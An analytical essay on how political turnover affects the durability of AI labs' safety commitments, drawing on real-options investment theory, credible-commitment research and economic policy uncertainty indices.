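# Political turnover and the durability of AI labs' safety commitments

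## What a safety commitment is and who can undo it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called labs, publish policies on how they will test those models and when they will withhold them. Governments also collect pledges from these companies and write their own rules. Most of these promises are about situations that have not happened yet. A lab may announce in 2026 that it will withhold any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, but not train such a model until 2029. A new US president will take office that January, and the officials the lab deals with, the laws it faces and its rivals' behaviour may all have changed since it made the promise. Will the lab still keep its promise, and what can labs and governments do now if they doubt it?

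A *safety commitment* is a stated promise by a lab or a government to test, secure, restrict, disclose or halt AI systems under given conditions. *Political turnover* means a change in which party or faction controls a presidency, a legislature or a government. A sitting president who changes their mind can move policy just as far, but that is not turnover, and nobody can predict its timing from an election calendar.

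The best-known commitments are in *frontier safety frameworks*, which are labs' published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their core as "if-then commitments", in which the developer responds in a set way if a model reaches a predefined level of capability. That capability is usually something like real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the response may be tighter security, limits on release, or a halt. One lab piloted the first framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a regularly updated comparison by the evaluation group METR. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide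 for their own revision.

### Seven forms of commitment

A safety commitment can be a lab's own policy, a pledge to a government, an agreement with an agency, an executive order, an agency rule, a statute or a treaty, in rough order from weakest to strongest. The procedures that follow are American because most of the leading labs are American.

A lab's leadership can rewrite the lab's own safety policy, or framework, as quickly as it can upload a file. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and found nine files that a company had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with the current version. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within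 thirty days. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office. Neither set of rules prevents a lab from weakening its commitments.

**A pledge to a government.** In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more joined that September and promised "internal and external security testing" of their systems before release (White House, 2023). Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, doubted from the start how much force such pledges would have without legislation. Under the Trump administration, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee.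 Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as telling the industry to police itself.

Undoing a pledge requires no procedure. The company can stop doing what it pledged, or the government can stop asking about it, and there may be no clear date when the pledge ended.

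A lab and a government agency can agree on working terms, for instance that the agency will test new models before release. Such an agreement is more solid than a pledge because people get hired and secure rooms get built to carry it out. But unless it is a contract with penalties, either side can withdraw, usually after a short notice period. A new administration can also weaken the agreement without withdrawing, by giving the agency other work or fewer staff. The terms may also be secret, in which case outsiders cannot tell if they change. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government's voluntary framework for testing models includes a 30-day review window during which submitted models are kept in high-security environments. The White House declined to publish the framework document.

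An **executive order** is a written directive from the president that has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. A later president can revoke it with another order, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). Revocation can take as little as a day, because transition teams draft orders in advance and an order can take effect before it is officially published.

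Presidents can go on reversing one another's orders for decades. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within weeks of an inauguration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Before the 2024 election the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warned that US policy on AI was "particularly vulnerable to change" because the White House, without a comprehensive law from Congress, had built it through executive action. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Congress can make an order harder to undo by writing it into law, as it later did with Trump's first-term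 order creating the American AI Initiative.

An agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to repeat the process that created it: publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, and give reasons that will hold up in court. This commonly takes a year or more.

The *Congressional Review Act* of 1996 gives Congress a much faster way to cancel a recent agency rule. Congress passes a joint resolution that the president signs, and the Senate needs only a simple majority because the resolution can't be filibustered (the delaying tactic that means most bills need 60 of the 100 votes). The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) describes the procedure. After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can pull the resolution out of committee, and floor debate lasts at most ten hours. The window for using this procedure is 60 days of session, and if Congress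 adjourns for the year before it closes, the new session gets a full window. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules from the last months of the old administration. A cancelled rule counts as never having taken effect, and the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law to allow it. An administration that finishes an AI rule too late in its term may therefore lose the rule and make it harder for a friendly successor to bring it back.

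Congress has used the Act against 43 rules: one in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022 and 23 in 2025–2026. Each of those two-year periods began with a change of party in the White House. This is to be expected, since presidents seldom approve the repeal of their own agencies' rules.

Congress can repeal a federal **statute** only by passing another one, which takes majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The president can *veto* the repeal by refusing to sign it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents* lists 2,596 vetoes and 112 overrides up to December 2024. Those totals slightly overstate the veto's strength, because most early vetoes blocked minor bills that benefited particular people or companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket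 Vetoes* (2019) reports that Congress overrode 38 of 245 ordinary vetoes, or 15.5%, from 1961 to July 2019. Still, a president who supports a statute can usually protect it from a Congress that wants to repeal it. Repeal also takes at least months, and often there are never enough votes for it.

A state's legislature and governor can repeal a state law in much the same way. Congress can also override it through *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. California's frontier AI law therefore depends on both state and federal elections. A president generally cannot override it by order alone, and needs Congress, an agency to which Congress has given the power, or a court.

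Joining a treaty takes a two-thirds vote of the US Senate. The Constitution has no clause on withdrawal, and presidents have left treaties on their own authority after giving whatever notice the text required. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. A treaty is the strongest form of commitment on paper, but it can be quicker to undo than an ordinary statute, at least when the president wants to leave. The other parties may continue without the United States, though they may see little reason to.

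### What it means for a commitment to last

People who say that a commitment "survived" an election can mean that its text still exists, that the text still requires as much as it did before, or that the lab or agency is still doing what the text requires.

Suppose a lab publishes a safety policy in 2026 that makes two commitments. Before the lab releases any model, an outside body will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and the lab will publish a summary of the results within thirty days. An election then brings in a government with no interest in such tests. The lab keeps the policy on its website under the same title, but the next version says that an outside body "may" do the testing "where practicable". The lab then releases a model without outside testing and publishes no summary within thirty days. A journalist who checks whether the lab still has a safety policy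 will find that it does, even though the lab has weakened the commitment to testing and broken the commitment to publish a summary, which it had left unchanged.

xAI has already made this kind of verb change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compared two versions of the company's framework and found that the August text has "may" throughout where the February text had "would." Zhu looked for such shifts across the industry by tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions, and 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure deserves some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently. But the imbalance is large, and a count of how many labs have a framework would not show it.

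Obedience is the hardest of the three to observe. The labs decide what safety means, run the tests and interpret the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this circularity as the central weakness of voluntary commitments. Governments can also leave their own promises unfulfilled. In January 2009 Obama signed an order meant as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open fifteen years later. Conversely, a lab may keep running a test long after the rule that required it has gone, because its customers ask for the results or because the team that runs the test is still there.

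### How an election reaches a lab

The direct channel consists of the laws a government passes or repeals, what it buys, and the penalties it imposes or declines to impose on a lab. These can take effect very quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. This happened without a change of government and under an administration that mostly opposed regulation, so the use of state power over labs does not always follow a party's platform. Purchasing is a milder tool. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework includes what the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls a "procurement gate", a condition on what the government buys. Its value depends on whether the next administration is willing to enforce it.

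Political turnover can affect a safety commitment indirectly, by changing what a lab expects future governments to require. Safety work takes money and time, and a rival that skips it can ship sooner or charge less. Suppose Lab A is deciding whether to spend heavily on protecting its models from theft. The spending is easier to justify if Lab A expects the next government to require the same of every lab, because it would only be paying early for something its competitors will also have to pay for. Otherwise, it bears the expense alone. A shift in the polls can therefore change the lab's decision immediately, months before an election and perhaps years before any law changes.

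The two channels can also have opposite effects. A lax government removes the direct pressure, but a lab that expects a strict one to follow has a reason to keep employing its testers. The indirect channel is hard to study because a lab that weakens its policy shortly before an election may be reacting to the likely result or to a competitor's new model, and the two look alike from outside.

There is little direct evidence on these questions. The first White House pledges and the first framework both date from 2023, and the US presidency has changed hands once since. Only seven companies have published more than one labelled version of a framework. One handover and seven companies are too few to estimate precisely how elections affect AI labs.

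Other industries have been through many more elections than AI has. Economists have followed thousands of firms across elections, and political scientists have followed laws and executive orders over decades. We can learn a good deal from their work about how long promises last when power changes hands, but it covers power plants, factories and federal programmes, so each finding needs to be checked before anyone applies it to AI. One reason is that a lab may replace its best model within months, while a utility that builds a plant is committed to it for forty years. Another is that a study of thousands of firms can average out an unusual decision by one chief executive, but in a study of a dozen labs that decision may explain most of the results.

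## Theory: when to wait for an election and when to act before it

A lab considering an expensive safeguard in the year before an election can pay for it now or wait to see who wins. Economists have studied the same choice for factories, mines and shops, and found that waiting is often worth more than it seems, but only under certain conditions, which AI labs partly meet.

### The option value of waiting

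The textbook test for an investment is its *net present value*. A firm adds up what the project should earn, marks down the earnings that arrive later, subtracts the cost, and goes ahead if anything is left. This treats the choice as now or never. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, asked what a firm should do if it can also invest next year. (Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, published the paper in a journal in 1983.) He assumed that the investment is *irreversible*, so the firm cannot recover its money if conditions change, and that a firm which waits will learn something about the project's returns. Waiting also costs something, such as a year's lost output. His rule is to invest now only if

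cost of delay > (chance that next year's news shows the investment to be a mistake) × (expected size of the mistake).

Only bad news appears on the right-hand side, because the firm would have wanted to invest anyway if the news were good, so hearing good news early changes nothing. The rule applies to managers who enjoy gambling as well as those who dislike risk, but it requires the news to arrive soon. If nobody expects the uncertainty to shrink, the firm has no reason to wait, because it would learn nothing by waiting a year.

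Bernanke illustrated this with an economy that imports energy and doesn't know whether a new cartel of energy exporters will last. Investors can buy energy-intensive machines, buy energy-saving ones, or hold on to their money. At first they don't take the cartel seriously and keep buying the energy-intensive machines. As the cartel survives, they become unsure and stop investing, even though either machine would earn something and idle money earns nothing. Once the cartel looks permanent, they put everything they have saved into energy-saving machines. Labs could respond similarly to a strict government that might not last.

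Dixit and Pindyck developed the general theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their 1997 paper, *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, restates its three conditions: the firm is uncertain about future profits, it can't get all its money back, and it can delay the decision. The chance to invest then resembles a financial option, a right to buy something without an obligation to. Investing uses up the option, so a project has to be worth its own cost plus the value of the option. The *option value of waiting* is what a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. It can be so large that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs, as McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*.

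The 1997 paper also qualified the usual emphasis on irreversibility. Waiting is valuable because the firm can still invest later on tolerable terms, so a firm with a single chance at a scarce permit gains nothing by holding back. A firm that can sell its investment and recover part of its money has a reason to invest sooner. AI safeguards vary a good deal in how easily they can be reversed. A secure data centre is close to irreversible, but a lab may be able to cancel a contract with an outside tester at a month's notice, so an uncertain election is a poor reason to delay signing one.

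### A safeguard that costs 100

Suppose the safeguard is a hardened facility for storing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It costs 100, none of which the lab can recover. If the next government brings in strict rules, the facility will be worth 180 to the lab, because the lab will need it to sell its models. Otherwise it will be worth 40. The lab thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and will know in a year which one has happened.

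Building now yields an average of half of 180 plus half of 40, minus 100, or 10. The result is positive, so the project passes the textbook test. If the lab waits, it will build only if the rules are strict, which gives it an even chance of gaining 80. That is worth 40 on average, or 36.4 in today's terms at a discount rate of 10%. Waiting is better by about 26, so the lab should wait unless a year without the safeguard would cost it more than that, for instance because a thief might copy the model or a customer might leave.

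Nearly all of this advantage comes from avoiding the loss of 60 that the lab would take if it built and then got a lax government. At even odds, that is an expected loss of 30, or 27.3 after discounting. But waiting postpones an expected gain of 10 by a year, which lowers its value by 0.9. The size of the upside hardly affects the advantage. Ignoring discounting, waiting is ahead by 30, and would still be if the facility were worth 280 under strict rules, because the lab would collect the extra 100 on either plan.

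The result changes if the safeguard is worth more under a lax government:

| Value without strict rules | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 36.4 | Wait |
| 80 | 30 | 36.4 | Wait |
| 95 | 37.5 | 36.4 | Build now |
| 120 | 50 | 45.5 | Build now |

The switch comes at about 93. Between 93 and 100, the safeguard would lose a little money under a lax government, but the lab should build it anyway because delay costs more than the expected loss. Above 100, the safeguard pays for itself whoever wins, so the election result wouldn't change the lab's decision and waiting only postpones the benefit. Labs should therefore build safeguards worth having under either government without waiting for the election. I would guess that this group includes basic protection against theft but not software for filing reports in one regulator's preferred format.

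The result also depends on the chance of strict rules. With the example's original values, the project passes the textbook test once that chance exceeds 43%, but waiting remains better until it reaches about 89%. A lab can therefore be fairly confident about an election and still do better by waiting for the result.

An election shows who will govern, but it may take much longer to learn what they will do. Suppose that one party's victory raises the chance of strict rules to 75% and the other's lowers it to 25%. Building has an expected gain of 45 if the first party wins and an expected loss of 25 if the second wins, in which case the lab doesn't build. If the lab makes its final decision right after the election, waiting is worth 22.5, or 20.5 after discounting. The advantage of waiting over building now falls from 26 to about 10. A lab that expects vague campaign promises and slow rule-making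 therefore has much less reason to wait than one that expects the new president to sign an order on the first day.

The time left until the election also matters. If each year without the safeguard costs the lab 10, waiting one or two years is still better than building now, but waiting three is not. In *Wait-and-See*, Stokey (2013) found a similar pattern in a model where firms know that a tax will change but don't know the new rate. The firms always pause investment at some stage, but not immediately if the change is far off. After the change, they carry out the projects they had saved up, and investment booms for a while. Some of the investment that seems lost before an election may therefore only be delayed.

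### What the example leaves out

The break-even figure of 26 includes only the lab's own losses. Suppose a year without the safeguard carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 worth of damage to other people. The expected harm is 50, so society would be better off if the lab built now, but a lab that doesn't have to pay for the damage would still prefer to wait. This is probably the most serious objection to using the model as advice, because the severe risks covered by frontier safety frameworks are mostly risks to people outside the lab.

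The harm may be irreversible too. Bernanke noted that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had earlier found a similar premium on caution in work on preserving the environment. A lab may be unable to take back the release of a model, particularly if it lets others download the weights. If the option value of waiting is a reason to delay a safeguard, it is at least as strong a reason to delay the release.

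The example also assumes that only the rules change during the year, but AI may change more than the rules do. A facility that suits this year's model may be too small for the next one, which reduces the value of building early, but a more capable model also makes a year without protection more dangerous. Bernanke considered a similar problem, in which firms decide whether to buy the current generation of computers or wait for something better and cheaper. He answered that they should consider how much they can expect to learn in the short run, as well as how much the machines will improve. Some labs may sensibly delay a safeguard just because they expect AI to change.

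Stokey's firms can wait because each project belongs, or will probably belong, to one firm. If several firms could take the same project at once, they would race for it and nobody would wait. But rivalry doesn't always favour speed. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of models in which competitors respond to one another, distinguishes markets that reward the first mover from those that reward the second. A lab might win government customers by securing its models first, or save money by waiting to copy a published method. If most safety methods are easy to copy, competition could make each lab wait for another to pay for the research.

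### Doubt about whether a reform will last

An election has a date, and the lab knows more once it has passed. Doubt about a policy can also persist for as long as the policy does. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, which a journal published in 1991, tried to explain why private investment had responded so weakly to economic reforms. In his model a firm can move its capital into an activity that the reform favours. The move has an entry cost, and leaving again has an exit cost. In any year there is a probability π that the reform collapses and the old policy returns. If the collapse would make the firm leave, the firm should move only if

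extra annual return ≥ ρ × entry cost + π × (entry cost + exit cost),

where ρ is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. The term with ρ is the ordinary annual cost of the money spent on entry. The term with π is the price of doubt, which acts as a tax on investment.

The tax can be heavy. If entry and exit costs together equal three-quarters of the cost of the capital, a 10% chance of reversal cancels out a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points a year, and a 20% chance cancels out 15 points. Rodrik put the 7.5-point subsidy at two or three times a reasonable real interest rate. He also found that replacing a bad but secure policy with a reform that raises the return on capital by 10 points makes investment less attractive if investors put the reform's chance of collapse above 13.3%. A modest safety rule that everyone expects to last could therefore bring more spending than an ambitious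 one that half the industry expects the next government to repeal.

Rodrik's model is compatible with the point that lasting uncertainty gives a firm no reason to wait. The firm in his model stays out because it expects to lose too much, on average, when the reform collapses, not because it is waiting for news. A lab could hold back for either reason, and the remedies differ. Announcing the rules earlier helps a lab that is waiting for information, while a lab that doubts the rules will last needs evidence that they will.

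The chance of reversal may itself depend on how many firms invest. Firms that have moved into exporting, for instance, will lobby to keep the trade policy that made exporting profitable. Rodrik showed that the same reform can then end in two ways. If firms expect it to last, they invest, which gives them a reason to defend it and helps it last. If they expect it to fail, few invest or defend it, and it fails. A rule requiring AI labs to run costly tests before release could work the same way. Once several labs have built test facilities, they have a reason to oppose repeal, since it would let a cheaper rival skip the tests. If every lab expects repeal and none builds facilities, no lab has this reason to defend the rule.

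Early investment can also outlast the reform. Firms that have already moved will stay if the reversal is small compared with the cost of leaving. A lab that has already paid for a test facility therefore has a further reason to keep testing after a repeal.

When applied to AI, the model's weakest premise is that a collapsed reform never comes back. Where two parties alternate in power, a rule that one repeals may return four or eight years later, so the investment keeps some of its value. The direction of the expected change matters too. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, point out that tax rates usually stay the same for years and then jump. In their model, this kind of uncertainty speeds up investment. A firm that fears losing a tax credit has a reason to invest while the credit lasts. A lab with a government grant for safety work might likewise hurry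 to spend it before an election.

### Why governments bind their successors

Firms would invest more readily if they could believe the government's promise. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because whoever made it either can't break it or would be harmed by breaking it. Governments need such commitments even when nobody expects them to lose office.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government doesn't want people to build houses. The government announces that it won't build flood defences, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the government pays for the defences. This is *time inconsistency*: the plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer best when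 the time comes to carry it out. In a later paper, Kydland and Prescott described mathematically how a planner who works out the best policy again after the first period, taking earlier decisions as given, departs from the original plan. *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) stresses that this was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot and no conflict between groups. The committee for the Nobel Prize in economics (2004) found the same difficulty in many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy.

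A government may be unwilling to carry out a threat to shut down unsafe AI models once people depend on them. For example, a government announces that it will shut down any model that lacks a certain safeguard. A lab releases one anyway, and within a year hospitals and banks depend on it. A shutdown would now hurt them, so the government grants an extension. If the lab expected the extension, it had little reason to build the safeguard.

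The argument holds only if people look ahead, their present choices depend on what they expect the government to do, and the government is free to reconsider. A government that faces the same choice repeatedly may enforce a burdensome rule to protect its reputation, though a reputation is worth less to officials who will be gone in two years. A binding rule can also leave everyone worse off, because the government can't drop the requirement if it learns that the safeguard doesn't work.

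Political scientists worry instead that today's officials will lose power to people who want something else. Terry Moe argued in 1989 that this prospect shapes the design of agencies from the beginning. Officials *insulate* a policy, for example by giving it to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, or by writing detailed procedures that a successor must follow. adambrown.info's reading notes, *Moe*, quote his view that opponents will look for chances to impose structures that "inhibit the agency's performance". The bargaining can therefore produce an agency that is hard to abolish and bad at its job.

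Insulation costs its makers something too, because rules that stop a successor from steering the agency also stop the founders. Rui de Figueiredo (2000) objected that earlier theories ignored how much the electoral prospects of competing groups differ. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a party expects to govern for a share *p* of the time. Insulation costs it *c* in lost control for each year in office, and saves it *d* in damage for each year that its opponents govern. Insulation is worthwhile if

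(1 − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *c*.

A party that expects to govern 80% of the time should insulate a rule only if the damage is more than four times the harm from losing control. For a party that expects to govern 30% of the time, the threshold is about 0.43 times that harm. On this reasoning, a party has the strongest motive to lock in an AI rule when it doesn't expect to return to office for a long time.

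The argument also assumes that officials care what happens after they leave and that insulation works. They seem to act as if they care. Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation* found that US political appointees hand more power to civil servants who share their views, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over. It is less certain that insulation works, because staff can leave. Cameron and de Figueiredo's *Quitting in Protest* (2020) models an agency under extreme presidents of opposite views who alternate in office. In the model, moderate officials who care about policy quit, which leaves the agency with extremists and poor performers. An AI testing agency could be especially likely to lose staff this way, since its experts could probably find work at the labs.

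In a 1994 comparison of telephone regulation in five countries, Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller started from a problem that investors face. A telephone company can't dig up its cables and take them elsewhere, so once it has laid them, a government can win votes by forcing prices down. The company foresees this and doesn't invest. Levy and Spiller argued that a government's promise of fair treatment becomes believable when there are limits on what the regulator may decide, limits on the government's power to change the system, and institutions, such as independent courts, that enforce both. A well-drafted law gives investors little protection in a country where the government can ignore the courts.

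*Private Investment and Political Uncertainty (2000)* considers a related idea, that political checks and balances help governments restrain their own opportunism towards investors. Canes-Wrone, Ponce de León and Thieme found some evidence for this in *Electoral Cycles, Investment, and Institutional Constraints in Developing Democracies*. Across 57 countries, investment fell less around elections where the executive faced stronger constraints. But these checks protect whatever policy is already in place. If a country has no AI safety rules, they make it harder to pass some, and labs may find a promise to keep policy unchanged more believable than any other.

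### Three predictions

The work on irreversible investment implies that a lab will delay some spending on safeguards when an upcoming election might bring strict rules. Spending that the lab can't recover should fall as the election approaches and rise afterwards, with a larger rise if the stricter side wins. The fall should be greatest when the vote is expected to be close and the parties differ clearly on AI. Spending on cancellable contracts and on safeguards that are worthwhile under either government should change little.

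Some labs can't wait, because they are about to release a model and need some safeguard now. They may **hedge towards the stricter regime**. Suppose meeting the lax standard costs 60, meeting the strict one costs 100, and upgrading later from lax to strict costs another 100. Ignoring discounting, building to the strict standard now is cheaper on average if the chance of strict rules is above 40%, because the lab pays an extra 40 to avoid a possible bill of 100. Bernanke suggested extending his model to a related choice, between restrictive technologies and flexible ones that cost more. Even before any law requires it, a hedging lab's safeguards should resemble the strictest rules it thinks likely.

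A lab might also **move early to shape the rules**. It builds a safeguard, publishes the method and urges lawmakers to make it the standard, so that its rivals have to pay for a safeguard it already has. This follows from Rodrik's point that early investors come to defend a policy. Spending would rise before the election, as with hedging, but a hedging lab has no need to lobby. A lab shaping the rules should lobby for requirements close to its own practice and against stricter ones.

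All three predictions assume that labs consider elections when they plan their safety spending. If labs instead strengthen or weaken their safeguards in response to competitors' model releases, the predictions explain little of what they do.

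## What indices and surveys of policy uncertainty show about firms

The theory of irreversible investment predicts that labs will put off some safety spending until they know who will govern. Testing such a prediction requires a measure of *policy uncertainty*, which is doubt about who will make policy, what they will do and when, and what effects their actions will have. Economists can't observe this doubt directly, so they count words in newspapers and company transcripts, or ask managers how unsure they are.

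### How the newspaper index works

The best-known measure is the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index, which Baker, Bloom and Davis described in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). Each month they search ten large US newspapers for articles that contain at least one term from each of three groups:

- "economic" or "economy"
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

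They divide each newspaper's count by the number of articles it printed that month, since a paper that prints more articles will contain more matches. They then divide the result by the newspaper's own standard deviation for 1985–2009, a measure of how much its share of matches usually varies, so that a paper with erratic coverage doesn't dominate the average. Finally, they average the ten papers and rescale the series to a mean of 100 over the same period.

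Suppose there were only two newspapers. In Paper A, 0.2% of articles usually match, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and this month 0.4% do. In Paper B, the usual share is 0.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, and this month it is 0.1%. Dividing this month's shares by the standard deviations gives 4 for Paper A and 5 for Paper B, an average of 4.5. The average is usually 3, so the index is 150. Averaging the raw shares would have given 179, because the jump in Paper A would have outweighed the small increase in Paper B.

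Baker and colleagues chose the policy terms through a large audit. Students used a 65-page manual to judge whether each of 12,009 articles published between 1900 and 2012 discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The researchers then tried about 32,000 combinations of terms and kept the one that best matched the students' judgements. They left out "tax" because it brought in too many irrelevant articles, such as a bond market report that mentioned taxable securities. An index based on the students' judgements has a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated index in quarterly data for 1985–2012. However, the students read only articles that already contained words for the economy and for uncertainty, so the audit is a good test of the policy terms but can't measure how many articles express uncertainty in other words.

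Political conflict alone does not raise the index. Newspapers printed more than 8,000 articles about the partial shutdowns of the US government in late 1995 and early 1996, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index did not spike. The index also reflects uncertainty about policy decisions more than uncertainty about political turnover. Of the articles that student reviewers judged relevant, 68% discussed what the decisions would be or when they would come, while only 10% discussed who would make them, though that share triples in presidential election years. Only 5% of the relevant articles were mainly about a decline in uncertainty.

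### What happens to investment when the index rises

Recessions make people uncertain and also reduce investment for other reasons, so a correlation between the index and investment would prove little. Baker and colleagues therefore compared firms that depend on the government to different degrees. They estimated the share of each industry's revenue that comes from federal purchases, which is 78% for makers of guided missiles and space vehicles but very small in most industries. They then checked whether firms in the more dependent industries cut back more when the index rose. This comparison removes the effect of a recession that hits all firms equally.

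In a sample of about 21,600 listed US companies from 1985 to 2012, firms that relied more on sales to the federal government did cut back more. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the federal government, the rise in the index between 2006 and 2012 implies a one-off drop of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. It also implies a drop of 4.6 points in the firm's annual employment growth, which is more than the sample's average growth of 3.4%. There was no significant effect on sales, which fits the theory because a firm that postpones a new factory can go on selling what its old ones make.

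Baker and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to the position of AI labs than the evidence on missile sales, because it covers uncertainty about regulation. They built indices for particular policy areas by requiring extra terms, such as "hospital" for health care. Health care firms invested less when uncertainty about health policy rose, and financial firms did the same when uncertainty about financial regulation rose. The federal government buys very little from financial firms, so regulation is the likelier explanation for their response. However, the effect on financial firms was only about a sixth of the effect on health care firms, and neither group showed a significant change in employment.

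The estimates for the economy as a whole come from a *vector autoregression*, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. The monthly version includes the policy uncertainty index, share prices, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, employment and industrial production. A shock is any part of a rise in the index that the equations did not predict. In the model, a shock as large as the actual rise from 2005–06 to 2011–12 is typically followed by falls of 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. In a quarterly version, investment falls by about 6%.

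Baker, Bloom and Davis chose the word "foreshadows" carefully. Policy uncertainty may cause the falls, or it may worsen a downturn that started elsewhere. It may also have no effect, and the index may just summarize bad news that the other variables miss. They think this last possibility is hard to reconcile with their results on individual firms, but they don't rule it out. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to the model, the estimated fall in industrial production shrank by a third or a half, depending on which of the two measures they assigned the shared movements to. In the abstract of their 2015 working paper, they wrote that policy uncertainty "reduces" investment in sensitive industries, but in the journal version a year later they changed this to "is associated with" reduced investment.

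Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion used the same index in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016) and also found that investment falls when the index rises. The fall is larger at firms whose investments are harder to reverse. The option value of waiting would produce this pattern, but so might an ordinary recession if it does more harm to firms that own specialised equipment. The result is still better evidence for waiting than a fall in total investment would be.

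### Measuring doubt inside the firm

The EPU index has a single value for the whole country, but companies may worry about different bills. In *Firm-Level Political Risk* (2019), Tarek Hassan, Stephan Hollander, Laurence van Lent and Ahmed Tahoun measured each company's worries from its earnings calls, the quarterly conversations in which managers present results and take questions from analysts. They estimated the share of each call that dealt with political risk by looking for political phrases close to words such as "risk" and "uncertainty". Companies with a high share cut back on hiring and investment, lobbied more and made more political donations. After discussing a particular political topic, a company tended to lobby more on it in the next quarter.

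Most of the variation in their measure was between individual firms, and industry or national trends could not explain it. A national index may therefore miss most of the political risk that a particular lab faces. The lobbying result also suggests that firms can try to change policy instead of waiting. Privately owned labs hold no public earnings calls, so researchers can apply the method to Google or Microsoft but not to every leading AI developer.

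Surveys can reach private firms, but the answers often mix politics with other concerns. The National Federation of Independent Business, an association of small US firms, reported an uncertainty index of 90 for September 2026, against a historical average of 68. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) quotes the federation's chief economist on rising costs, interest rates and the difficulty of finding staff, and an outside economist on energy prices and the war in Iran. The index does not separate uncertainty about government policy from these other concerns.

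An experiment can better isolate the effect of uncertainty. *The cost of not knowing*, a 2026 article for the European Central Bank by Andersson, Bobasu and colleagues, cites one in which Dibiasi, Mikosch and Sarferaz questioned Swiss managers. An increase in uncertainty from outside the firm significantly reduced the investment the managers expected to make in the short and medium term. Researchers could do something similar with AI executives by describing a strict law and a lax one, varying the chance of each, and asking how much the executives would spend on testing and security. The answers would be more useful than general opinions about AI rules, because executives who want weaker rules have a reason to complain that uncertainty is holding their firms back, and a trade association that sponsors the survey may want to hear that complaint.

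### Uncertainty since the 2024 election

In Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States (USEPUINDXM)*, the monthly index was 95 in October 2024, slightly below its long-run average. It rose to 161 in November, when Trump won the election, and to 229 in February 2025, his first full month in office. It was 267 in March 2026 and 212 in April.

The index rose by two-thirds within a month after the November 2024 election, whereas it should have fallen if the result had settled most of the doubt about policy. One election can't establish a rule, but this one fits the point that people can learn who will govern without learning what those leaders will do. A lab that delayed a decision until that November to get a clearer view of policy probably wouldn't have got one.

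These monthly figures combine the newspaper count with measures of tax provisions due to expire and of disagreement among professional forecasters about government purchases and consumer prices. The newspaper count alone can be much higher; Baker and colleagues put it at 387 for January 2026, when the combined index was about 266. The combined figures also change after publication. The March 2026 figure was 260 in the first release and 267 in a later one.

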